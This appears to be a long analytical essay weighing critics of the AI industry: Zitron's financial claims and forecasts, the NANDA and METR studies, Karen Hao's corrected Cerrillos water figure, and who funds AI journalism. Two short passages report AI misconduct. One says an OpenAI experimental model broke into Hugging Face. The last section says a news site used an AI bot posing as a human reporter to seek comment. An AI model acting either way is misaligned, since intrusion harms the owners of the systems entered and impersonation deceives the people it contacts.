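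Zitron's claim that inference costs more than OpenAI earns looks weak on both the audited and the leaked figures. On the audited figures, OpenAI had about 43 cents of each dollar of sales left after the cost of revenue. If all the leaked inference spending counts, and it rose by another $700 million in the last quarter as it had in the one before, the year's bill would be about $13 billion, almost exactly what OpenAI earned. That would still be a terrible business once research and salaries are added, but OpenAI would be spending far less than two dollars on inference for each dollar of sales.

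OpenAI lost billions of dollars in 2025, though the amount depends on what is counted. Zitron's headline compared net losses of $5.09 billion in 2024 and $38.5 billion in 2025. The later figure includes a very large charge, itemized in his article, for the rise in value of investors' stakes before OpenAI converted to a for-profit company. The operating loss, which excludes that charge, rose from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion. Zhao reports that people familiar with the accounts preferred a figure of about $8 billion, but this also excludes pay in shares and computing covered by Microsoft's credits. OpenAI would have to pay for both in some other way, so the operating loss is the fairest of the three figures. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) used the operating loss.

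The accounts also weakened the accusations of fraud that Zitron had been making that spring. Piper noticed that his articles from 2024 and 2025 mostly argued that businesses weren't using AI, while those from 2026 relied increasingly on accusations of fraud. He had compared OpenAI with FTX and written, "While I don't have proof, I would bet" that it counted free tokens as revenue. The auditors had accepted revenue of $13.07 billion, although auditors do sometimes miss fraud. Zitron reported the figure without mentioning that he had doubted it seven months before.

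### The 95% figure

Zitron's argument also depends on companies getting little from AI, since satisfied customers might keep paying for it. Skeptics' favorite evidence is *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project, which reported that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. Challapally, Pease, Raskar and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

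The 95% figure applies to tools built for a particular task, such as processing a company's contracts. About 60% of the organizations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use successfully. Journalists, encouraged by the report's own summary, wrote that 95% of pilots failed. But only 20% of the organizations ran a pilot, so a quarter of those that tried succeeded. General chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better: 50% of organizations ran a pilot and 40% reported success.

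A tool counted as successful only if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, which is a strict but vague standard. The researchers relied on these accounts, did not examine company finances, and described their figures as only directionally accurate. An executive who had not yet measured a tool's effect could easily end up among the 95%, so "no return" is too strong a description of that group. People who answer surveys at conferences are also not a random sample of business.

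NANDA also develops technology that lets AI agents work together, and the report recommends agents that learn from experience as the way to join the successful 5%. NANDA therefore has an interest in showing that current tools fail and that better ones would work. Skeptics who cite the failures seldom mention the recommendation, or the report's finding that workers at over 90% of the companies regularly used their own AI tools at work.

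METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a stronger study for the skeptics in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterward they believed it had made them about 20% faster. This is good evidence against trusting people's reports of their own productivity, including those from the people NANDA interviewed. The study is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers in late 2026, who use much better tools. Piper made the same objection to Zitron's reliance in 2026 on studies from the previous two years.

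### The prediction record

In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu checked how Zitron's forecasts had turned out. He began after seeing a Reddit post that mocked a few of them, because he couldn't tell whether its author had chosen them fairly. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions that didn't favor right or wrong ones, read or skimmed the articles it linked to, and corrected its reading where he disagreed. He dropped predictions that were untestable or bound to come true, and scored the rest against events if enough time had passed.

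The forecasts Luu dropped included one that the Reddit user had counted as a failure. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a great deal more money, and it raised the money. Luu thought the forecast was almost uninformative, since any company that loses money must do one or the other. He was right to leave it out, and fair to point out that the Reddit user had misread it.

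Luu found Zitron "wrong on roughly everything." The table includes examples from Luu's review, two of which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*. The first row comes from Piper's article and the last from Zitron's own reporting on OpenAI.

| What Zitron said | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024: generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing" | Models improved faster over the next two years than over the previous two |
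| November 2024: Meta is "kind of a dying company" | Its revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
| Google's forecast of 500 million Gemini users by the end of the year was absurd enough to fire its chief executive over | Gemini had 750 million |
| Cursor, which makes a coding tool, would go for a fire-sale price, and $10 billion was not plausible | It sold for $60 billion in 2026 |
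| The bubble would pop "no later than Q2 2026" | It had not popped by December 2026 |
| November 2025: no visible path to $13 billion in revenue for OpenAI that year | $13.07 billion |

Luu thinks Zitron's reasoning is worse than his score. To argue that Meta was dying, Zitron cited an outside firm's estimate of Facebook's traffic when he could have looked at Meta's revenue. The journalist Timothy B. Lee checked a spreadsheet in which Zitron estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion, a total low enough to suggest that the company was exaggerating. Zitron had left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice, and treated two autumn months as one. The discrepancy disappeared when Lee fixed these errors.

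The review has weaknesses, several of which Luu admits. He started it when he was too tired for other work, nobody else independently scored the predictions, and he is almost certain the post contains errors. One reader persuaded him that a forecast he had applied to GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. He also treats Zitron's insults as statements of probability, some above 99.9999%. Writing that a chief executive should lose his job over a forecast shows great confidence, but it doesn't specify a probability.

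A bigger limitation is that Luu cares mainly about what AI can do. He included financial predictions "for completeness" and says existing models would still have a large effect even if OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless. His review is therefore strong evidence against trusting Zitron on AI's abilities and on when a crash will come, but weaker evidence about whether the companies are worth what investors pay for them.

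Zitron's defenders make similar arguments. When simianwords, a commenter on Hacker News, collected Zitron's failed forecasts from 2024, one person replied that nobody can time a bubble and that Zitron's work is valuable for its data. Another pointed out that AI boosters keep announcing the end of office jobs. The first reply has some merit, but Zitron chose to name a date. Luu had already answered the second by arguing that one person's bad forecast doesn't improve anyone else's.

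Zitron has since become more careful about dates. He stood by his prediction but said it "isn't super useful to attach things to time," according to Luu, who found that most of his later forecasts either can't be tested or haven't come due. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* reports that when Vanity Fair asked about his mistakes, Zitron said he had learned a lot in two years. He once told the radio program *On the Media*, "I feel it in my soul," when asked how he could be certain of a collapse.

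In November 2026, Zitron addressed the complaint that "being early is the same thing as being wrong." In *Bursting Bubbles*, Zitron (2026) calls that attitude a form of cynicism and argues that bubbles are destructive and that ordinary people can't expect to get out in time. He is right that a warning can be useful to people who aren't trying to trade on it. A pension fund might reasonably have wanted to know in 2024 how much of its money depended on AI, even if prices went on rising for years. But a warning without a date can never be proved wrong, so readers have to judge it by its reasons. Some of Zitron's main reasons in 2024 were that models had stopped improving and that businesses had no use for them.

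### Useful and overvalued

Those reasons concern the claim that AI is useless, which Zitron still comes close to making. "I'm not convinced that this stuff is remotely essential to anyone," he says in IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*. The claim that AI companies are overvalued is different, because it could be true even if AI is useful. Piper's example is the internet, which became as important as its promoters had hoped, although many of the companies that investors backed in the 1990s went bankrupt.

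Evidence from late 2026 contradicts the first claim. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects that clients had paid for at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2. A system that matches a paid professional on two projects in five is useful, though a client would still need someone to catch the failures.

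Epoch AI, a research group, set a stricter test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, and the models had particular trouble identifying the key findings in research. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Employers often pay for work below the standard of their best staff, so these results are compatible with a large market for AI. They also give some support to Zitron's claim that AI is unreliable.

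His best evidence on usefulness comes from company profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and that share was flat. Companies evidently find it hard to make money from capable models. Still, 37% is far more than the 5% in the NANDA report, though the two surveys asked different questions. McKinsey's figure also counts companies, so it would stay flat even if those that already benefited began to benefit much more.

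OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales are growing quickly. According to a May headline from Wallstreetcn, which published Zhao's article, OpenAI took in nearly $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2024, although its user growth had stalled. Zitron put Anthropic's monthly revenue at $700 million in December 2025 and at $2.3 to $2.5 billion by April, and asked how it could have risen so fast. At those rates, the two companies would take in a combined $50 billion or so a year. Zitron told Vanity Fair that language models are "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry" without the financial engineering. He could still be right if a large part of the $50 billion comes from start-ups spending their investors' money, but he would have to show how much does.

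The claim that AI companies are overvalued has held up much better. In early 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before their new investment, about 56 times its 2025 revenue. Anthropic's commitments are even more demanding. At April's rate of sales, it would need about 15 years of its entire revenue to cover the $435 billion in commitments it can't cancel. Its sales had more than tripled in the previous four months, so 15 years is far too pessimistic if growth continues, and nobody outside the company knows exactly when the payments are due. Even so, Anthropic has to keep growing very fast for years to meet its commitments.

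Piper pays $100 a month for Claude and considers it a bargain, but she also thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic could both fail. She cites Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from 2025, earned more than it cost to run but not enough to cover its development before OpenAI replaced it. She estimates that American companies pay software engineers and testers about $250 billion a year. Even if AI took over a good part of that work, she doubts that coding alone could justify all the planned data centers unless the models keep improving.

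She thinks Zitron can't make this argument because he rejects too many of the figures it depends on. He also wants to make two opposite complaints, that the companies are building too many data centers and that many of them will never get built. If construction falls behind, the companies will have less unused capacity to pay for.

AI could become more useful and less profitable at the same time. Piper writes that a model as capable as GPT-4 now costs about a thousandth of what it did when GPT-4 came out. This is good for customers, but it means a company can charge high prices only while its model is better than its competitors'. A Hacker News reader quoted by Tsai expects many programmers to switch to cheaper models that anyone can download and run. If they do, OpenAI and Anthropic might struggle to pay for the computing they have ordered even as more people use AI. Piper thinks data center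 owners would still do well by running the free models, but she asks how much of their capacity they have already committed to particular companies. The contracts Zitron lists suggest they have committed a large share of it.

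## Karen Hao's "Empire of AI" and the corrected water figure

Zitron treats data centers mainly as debts, while Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI published in May 2025, is more concerned with the people who live near them. The book made the New York Times bestseller list, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *We need to talk about the gigantism of artificial intelligence*. One of the book's water figures was too high by a factor of a thousand. Hao and the critic who caught the error have both published their calculations, so anyone can check them.

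### The argument and its sources

Hao, a mechanical engineer by training, covered AI for MIT Technology Review and The Wall Street Journal. She argues that AI companies behave like colonial empires, though without the same overt violence. She writes that they seize other people's writing, art and data, along with land, energy and water, and pay workers in poor countries very little. They justify this much as empires did, by promising to benefit everyone and warning that a worse empire will win if they hold back. The Intercept (2026) replayed one such promise from 2019, when Sam Altman said AI had the potential to "eliminate poverty." In *Decolonizing the Future*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), Hao compared the companies to the British East India Company, which started as a trader and ended up ruling India.

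Hao objects to the "scale-at-all-costs" approach of training ever larger models on ever more data, not to AI in general. Her favorite alternative comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand. It asked its community for recordings and needed only a couple of hundred hours to build a speech recognition tool. This shows that a small group can make useful AI with everyone's consent, though a tool that transcribes one language can't replace a general-purpose model. Like Bender and Hanna, Hao thinks that doomers and boosters share a belief in AGI that she called "quasi-religious" in Democracy Now!'s *Empire of AI* (2026).

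Hao conducted about 300 interviews with some 260 people, including about 90 current or former OpenAI insiders and another 40 or so people from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI. Altman would not speak to her. OpenAI had let her spend three days inside the company in 2019, disliked the profile she wrote, and then refused to talk to her for three years. The profile seems to have helped her reporting as much as it hurt it, since she says many employees liked it and wanted to talk to her because of it. A company's refusal to talk also matters less when a reporter can compare the accounts of 90 insiders.

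She also reported from Kenya, where OpenAI had hired the outsourcing firm Sama to help build a filter for its models. Mophat Okinyi, who worked on the sexual content team, had a quota of 15,000 pieces of text a month. Some came from the internet and some from OpenAI's own models, which the company had prompted to invent horrific scenarios. Hao puts the pay at about $2 an hour. The work changed Okinyi, and his wife left him. When Hao first told this story in The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI responded, by her account, that the work was necessary to its mission.

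Many of the facts behind the comparison of a company to an empire can be checked, including the water figure, though nobody can really test the comparison itself.

### A thousand times too much

In 2019 Google applied to build a data center in Cerrillos, a working-class district of Santiago, Chile, with about 88,000 residents. Members of Mosacat, a local water activist group, read the 347-page filing and found that cooling the servers could take 169 liters of water a second. Hao wrote that the data center could therefore use "more than one thousand times the amount of water" that the district's population consumed in a year.

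Hao explained the calculation in an endnote. At 169 liters a second, a data center would use 5,329,584,000 liters in a year. In response to a freedom of information request, the area's public water utility, SMAPA, had given a figure of 5,097,946.72 for household use in Cerrillos in 2019. Hao took this to be liters, divided the first number by the second, and got 1,045.

In November 2025, Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism group in Washington, D.C., pointed out in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* that the utility's figure would leave each resident with less water a day than an adult needs to drink (Masley, 2025). The figure would make sense if it was in cubic meters, each of which holds 1,000 liters.

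| | As first printed | With the right units |
|---|---|---|
| Data center's maximum use in a year | 5.33 billion liters | 5.33 billion liters |
| Household use in Cerrillos, 2019 | 5.10 million liters | 5.10 billion liters |
| Household use per resident per day | 0.16 liters | 159 liters |
| Data center's use divided by household use | 1,045 | 1.045 |

Chileans use 170 to 180 liters a day on average, so only the right-hand column could be correct. Masley also found a document reporting SMAPA's total 2019 sales as 54,148,639 cubic meters, for an area with about 650,000 people. Cerrillos accounts for roughly a tenth of that, or 5.4 million cubic meters, which is very close to the number Hao had. The decimals in her number also suggested that it wasn't in liters, since a utility is unlikely to measure a district's annual consumption to the nearest hundredth of a liter.

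Another sign of the error appeared a few pages later in the same chapter, where Hao wrote that a planned Google data center in Uruguay would use two million gallons a day, as much as 55,000 people. The Chilean project's maximum was about twice that, yet by her arithmetic it equaled the consumption of some 90 million people.

### How the number got into the book

Hao had doubted the number before publication. In the comments under Masley's post, she explained that a Chilean journalist working with her had asked SMAPA whether it had given cubic meters by mistake. SMAPA never replied. Hao and the journalist then asked other Chilean journalists and organizations that had followed the dispute, and they corroborated the figure.

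That was a poor substitute for an answer, because a similar mistake was already going around in Chile. Around 2022, Vallejos Calderón, a law student who belonged to an environmental group in the nearby district of Quilicura, claimed in *Los costos de estar conectados* that the data center could use as much water in 24 hours as the households of Cerrillos used in a year. At 169 liters a second, it would have used about as much in 24 hours as the households did in a day. Hao didn't name the people she consulted, and they may have had nothing to do with his article, but people who have followed a campaign for years may have heard the same number many times. Dividing that number by the number of residents would have been a much better check. If Hao or her four fact-checkers tried it, they don't seem to have acted on the result.

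Masley had published his post by mid-November. Hao replied to him in the comments, acknowledged a substantial error on Twitter later that month, and explained it fully on her website on December 17. Hao (2025) thanked Masley by name, took "full responsibility" and printed the arithmetic with both sets of units. She responded better than Metz, who defended his misleading passage about Charles Murray by saying it was true.

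Hao's account of the cause is slightly generous to herself. She wrote that the utility's document gave its figures in liters. But in the translation she had posted under Masley's post, "liters" appears only where SMAPA copies the question, and the table beneath it has no units. SMAPA should have labeled its table, but its document doesn't clearly contain the wrong unit.

### Permitted water and actual water

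The corrected sentence in the book states that the data center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos." Masley had wanted a bigger change because the 169 liters a second was a maximum, and he thought readers would mistake it for normal use.

A company applying for water has to allow for every server running on the hottest day of the year with the cooling at full power. It also has a reason to ask for more than it expects to use, since going back for more later is harder. Masley compared Cerrillos with Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, which had permission to draw about as much water per day and used around 20% of it. From this he guessed that the Chilean site would have used about a million gallons a day.

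Google's existing data center in Quilicura is a better comparison because it is in the same city. According to Vallejos Calderón, Google holds rights there to 50 liters a second, or about 1.58 billion liters a year. The Cerrillos permit allowed about 3.4 times that amount. TIME gave a ratio of more than 14 because it compared the Cerrillos maximum with Quilicura's actual consumption, which it reported as just over 100 million gallons a year, or about 24% of what Google's rights there allow.

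If Cerrillos had also used a quarter of its allowance, it would have taken about 26% as much water as the district's households, which is still a lot for one building.

Hao refused to apply such a discount. She argued that researchers don't agree on how large it should be, and that companies can ask for more water after they build. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, to raise the limit at three existing data centers by 48%, citing hotter weather. Google's own figures partly support her caution. Its largest water user, a data center in Iowa, consumed about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, 70% of the maximum for Cerrillos, so a Google site can get much closer to that flow than Masley's estimate suggests.

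Even so, her new comparison holds only if the data center uses close to its maximum amount of water. That maximum is only 1.045 times what the households use, so the data center would have to use about 96% of it all year, including winter, to exceed them. "Could use" makes the sentence defensible, but few readers will guess how much depends on "could." She might have given the maximum and added that Google's site across town uses about a quarter of its own maximum.

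Masley's figures also have problems. He says Hao was off by a factor of 4,500, but only a factor of 1,000 is proven, and the rest comes from his guess about actual use. He also converted 3.8 million liters a day to 1.77 billion liters a year, but the correct figure is 1.39 billion. At that rate, the data center would have added about 2.6% to demand on the local water system, not the 3% he gives.

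### The other objections

Hao accepted another of Masley's main criticisms. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, citing researchers at the University of California, Riverside. Their figure was for withdrawal, all the water that data centers and the power plants supplying them take from a source. Most of that water goes back, and the researchers expected consumption, the part that evaporates, to be about a tenth as much. Hao changed the verb to "use" and explained that the total includes water for generating electricity. The old passage had also emphasized drinking water just before giving the total, although by Masley's estimate only about 3% of that total would be drinkable. She toned this down but didn't add his percentage or the figure for consumption.

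Hao made no changes in response to Masley's complaints about Uruguay and the United States. Masley objected, for instance, that she presented it as a scandal that over 80% of Uruguay's fresh water goes to industry and farming, when the share is similar almost everywhere. Hao had told him that most of his criticisms came down to "philosophical differences." That fairly describes their argument over whether a data center in the desert is a good use of water, but it is a weak answer about Uruguay, where a comparison with other countries would have helped readers. Masley still praised her for engaging with him and fixing what he considered the two major errors.

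Outlets that had repeated the number did less. Hao told Hendrix in May 2025 that Google's plan would consume more than a thousand times what residents did, and the transcript still included the claim without a note in June 2026. She repeated the claim in Democracy Now!'s June 2025 interview, *Empire of AI*, and it was still in that transcript ten days after her correction. When Democracy Now! rebroadcast the interview on January 1, 2026, the new transcript omitted the sentence, again without explanation. The edit didn't help anyone who had already heard the claim. Two outlets are too few to show how often this happens.

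### What is left of the case about local water

The error doesn't affect Hao's reporting on OpenAI or on Okinyi, which comes from different people and documents. It does weaken the chapter on the environment. Masley argues that if data centers take a modest share of local water and pay taxes, they are engaged in ordinary trade and the comparison with colonial plunder fails. But Hao also objects to who gets to decide. Residents of Cerrillos told her they believed that Google's taxes would go to the place where its offices were registered, and that they would get nothing in return for the water.

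The court case over Cerrillos gives Hao some support on this point and complicates both sides' calculations. Hao wrote that Google would take the water directly from the district's public source, and Masley compared it with the public utility's sales. But the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), an environmental court in Santiago, described groundwater from three wells to which the developer held its own rights. The effect on residents would therefore have depended on the aquifer that supplies the wells. The resident who brought the case argued that the authorities had already restricted new extraction from that aquifer. The environmental agency replied that its models ruled out significant harm.

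By then Google had changed its plan. In February 2022 it proposed cooling the servers with air, which would end the use of groundwater. The district government dropped its own lawsuit as a result, but one resident continued to litigate. In February 2024 the court partly reversed the permit, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Chile partially reverses Google data center permit over water use concerns*, and La Batalla, a local paper, reported that Google would not go ahead with the original design. Molly Taft wrote in a WIRED article republished by Undark (2025) that the court had ordered a reassessment of how climate change might affect the aquifer. A court could find that officials had approved a project too easily during a drought without relying on the thousandfold ratio.

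In Uruguay, the environment ministry refused to reveal how much water Google wanted, calling the number proprietary. A researcher, Daniel Pena, sued and won in March 2023. Google later switched to a cooling system that doesn't use water and cut the project to a third of its size. By Masley's figures, the original plan would have taken at most 1.5% of the water supplied by the system serving Montevideo, and probably closer to 0.3%. Those shares are small, but Uruguayans could not have known that while the ministry kept the number secret. Taft describes similar secrecy in Oregon, where a city fought a newspaper in court for months to avoid disclosing a Google data center's water use.

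The word "empire" doesn't quite suit the residents' victories, since colonial subjects could rarely get a company to redesign its project. Hao fairly presents the victories as proof that people can resist, though the campaigns took years. The switch to air cooling may also increase greenhouse gas emissions, because it generally takes more electricity.

### How much water data centers use

The most useful figures available in 2026 describe earlier years. In *The AI water issue is fake*, Willison quotes Masley as writing that all American data centers used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, or about 0.2% of national consumption. Most of that supported the ordinary internet. The figure predates much of the recent construction, so it is a weak guide to 2026. For Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix and has attracted many new data centers, the nonprofit Circle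 of Blue estimated 905 million gallons for 2025. That is about 0.12% of the county's water and about a thirtieth of what its golf courses use.

In a July 2026 interview with Jon Bateman on the Carnegie Endowment's podcast, Masley still argued that data centers do not use especially large amounts of resources (Bateman and Masley (2026)). The national figures support him, but a town can't use a national average to predict whether its own wells will run low. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, told Taft that water is not a nationwide crisis in the near term but that AI data centers will be "a big problem" where water is already scarce. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy and water use of computing, thinks people tend to exaggerate computing's environmental effects but says each project needs its own assessment. Hao often makes this point about location too. She has cited a Bloomberg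 analysis that found two-thirds of new data centers were going into water-scarce areas, though she overstated the finding by adding that these communities "do not have access to freshwater."

According to the latest figure, Google's data center in Santiago used 461 million liters of water in 2024, about 29% of its water rights in Quilicura. *Chile's AI Data Centers Are Draining Ancient Wetlands Dry*, Myle's summary of reporting by the news site Rest of World, equates this with the annual use of 8,500 households. That is 149 liters a day per household, roughly what one Chilean uses.

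## Who pays for AI journalism: Tarbell, OpenAI and their critics

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI responded to an NBC News story by asking who had paid the reporter. *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, published on October 15, reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. The nonprofits called the subpoenas overly broad and apparently meant to intimidate them. OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk and suggested that the groups had some connection to him.

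That December, Tani reported that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC. The story's author was on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays reporters to cover AI in other organizations' newsrooms. One of Tarbell's donors is the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and appeared in the NBC story as one of OpenAI's opponents. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

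OpenAI was right to want a disclosure, because readers of a story about an advocacy group's complaint should know if the group helps to pay the reporter. But the payment had little bearing on whether the story was true. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) had reported the accusations of one group, Encode, five days earlier. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that OpenAI was trying to undermine a California safety bill. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reported that OpenAI had served Calvin with two subpoenas, one for Encode and one for him personally. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, acknowledged the subpoenas but played them down as routine fact-finding, so the dispute was over why OpenAI had sent them.

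### How Tarbell works

Tarbell started in 2022. Its fellowship lasts a year, and Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists the steps for the next class. Applicants take a work test and interview with Tarbell before they meet any newsroom. Successful applicants then spend the summer on a remote course in AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments, and attend a weeklong summit. In September they start nine months of work at an outlet such as CBS News or MIT Technology Review. Salaries run from $75,000 to $120,000, and up to $135,000 for senior fellows.

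People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that once fellows arrive, they work under the newsroom's own editors and not under Tarbell, though none would discuss it on the record. The Verge treats its fellows much like junior employees. Tarbell had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner.

Nearly all of Tarbell's money comes from one donor. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $25,993,457 received since 2022.

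| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
| Seven smaller donors | $39,193 | Under 1% |

The institute that OpenAI complained about is therefore a minor donor, although Tallinn, who co-founded it, has given 14 times as much. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* names several funders missing from the list, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, so 89% may be a little high. The missing donations would have to be very large to change the overall picture.

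Manifund lists Tarbell under "AI governance, policy, and advocacy" and "AI safety fieldbuilding." Tarbell may not have chosen those labels, but they suggest that people who track this money see the fellowships as part of the movement's work.

In 2025, Marius Hobbhahn recommended one of the smaller grants to Tarbell, for $10,000. He runs Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1. He explained that several Tarbell journalists had contacted him for articles, and that they had read the papers, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than he was used to. His testimony about their work is useful because he could spot the errors. But the grant is awkward because a source for the fellows' stories helped to fund the fellows, which an editor handling a story about Apollo would want to know.

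### The $10 million program

In October 2026 Tarbell began paying newsrooms directly. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that it would give away $10 million by the end of 2027. The first $480,000 went to "Machine Gods," a new video podcast by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, the former hosts of *Hard Fork*, in partnership with NPR. Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that NPR's Power and Influence team got $250,000.

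Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, puts Tarbell's previous grants at $1,000 to $20,000 each and the new ones at $50,000 to $500,000, with a few possibly running into the millions. A year earlier, Tarbell had planned to begin institutional grants with $500,000, according to one of its fundraising appeals.

A show that relied on Tarbell grants for much of its budget could not leave as easily as Semafor did. Semafor took a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work, and it presumably lost little by doing so. Roose, who is well placed to know but was also about to receive Tarbell money, told Semafor that Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions.

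Newton argued in a 2024 essay, almost two years before this grant, that AI is "real and dangerous," so the grant can't explain his opinion. But that opinion is close to what Tarbell's main donor believes, and a funder can promote its views by finding people who already agree with it and helping them reach a larger audience. Open Philanthropy may have done the same at RAND when it backed Jason Matheny.

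Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said the new fund would let Tarbell support a wider range of perspectives. Newsrooms had until December 11, 2026, to apply, so it was too early to tell whether it would. A grant to someone like Ed Zitron or Emily Bender, who thinks the donors are wrong about AI, would be good evidence that he meant it.

### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily live program on technology and business hosted by the entrepreneurs Jordi Hays and John Coogan. The companies announced the sale on April 2, 2026, without disclosing the terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026). Shontell (2026) put the price at "hundreds of millions" in her headline, *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions*, while Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* puts it at more than $100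 million. Even $100 million is nearly four times the total Manifund lists for Tarbell.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement protected this. Sam Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us," according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). But the show now reports to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's political operation, and its staff will help with OpenAI's marketing outside the show. TBPN is also winding down its advertising business, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*. This frees the show from other sponsors but makes it more dependent on OpenAI.

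The promise covers who decides what goes on the air, but not the conflict of interest in discussing a company's products while helping to sell them. Most newspapers would not let a reporter do both.

It is harder to say whether the purchase changed the show. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its experimental models had broken into the AI site Hugging Face, Hays told viewers that "anywhere there's fear, there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions." The Columbia Journalism Review finds that the hosts' analysis stays close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation. Since Anthropic is OpenAI's rival, this looks more like sympathy for the industry than obedience to an owner. The hosts had also helped brands with online marketing before OpenAI bought the show, so they were probably never very hostile to business. Comparing how they covered OpenAI and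 its rivals before and after April would be more informative than one remark.

OpenAI also gives money to newspapers, though not to report on AI. In September 2026 it promised the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism, another $10 million, half of it in credits for OpenAI products. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that the fellowship program has put full-time AI engineers in 11 news organizations. At The Philadelphia Inquirer, the engineer built a chatbot that searches the paper's archives. Lenfest refuses to fund newsrooms that mainly want AI to replace human reporting and writing.

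The risk is that a paper comes to depend on OpenAI's goodwill, even though these engineers don't decide how it covers the company. The Inquirer's technology chief, Matt Boggie, said he would much rather experiment with OpenAI's credits than "on my own dime." He gave the example of processing 270,000 archive images at about 5 cents each. That comes to about $13,500, which is hardly enough to stop a newspaper from criticizing the company, but the engineers cost much more. Lenfest has invited all 11 newsrooms to apply again but expects to renew no more than half, so their managers have a reason not to offend the sponsor, though this isn't evidence that anyone has acted on it.

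OpenAI (2026) lists several other programs, including more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions for graduate students and faculty at two journalism schools and AI training that has reached more than 165 newsrooms abroad. In 2023 the company also helped fund the launch of an ethics initiative at New York University whose subjects include AI and journalism. Experts who might judge these arrangements can therefore have ties of their own. When Tani asked a leading thinker on media ethics about Tarbell, the person declined to comment because of ties to one of the organizations involved, which Tani didn't name.

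Some publishers sell OpenAI access to their archives. In June 2024, Time agreed to give the company access to 101 years of articles, according to ABC News' *News nonprofit sues ChatGPT maker OpenAI and Microsoft for 'exploitative' copyright infringement*. Time has also had four Tarbell fellows, and Naina Bajekal, its former executive editor, now directs communications at Coefficient Giving. A critic could use Time's ties to either side to explain one of its stories after the fact.

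Other publishers have a financial reason to be harder on OpenAI. The New York Times and Ziff Davis are suing it over copyright. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* accuses the Times of "aggressive and unreasonable litigation tactics." Readers should know about the lawsuits, as they should about Tarbell's donors, but neither makes a particular article wrong.

### The news site with no reporters

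In April 2026 a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin for comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called Acutus. Chen offered only a written interview. Calvin sent a screenshot to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026) that Chen was almost certainly software.

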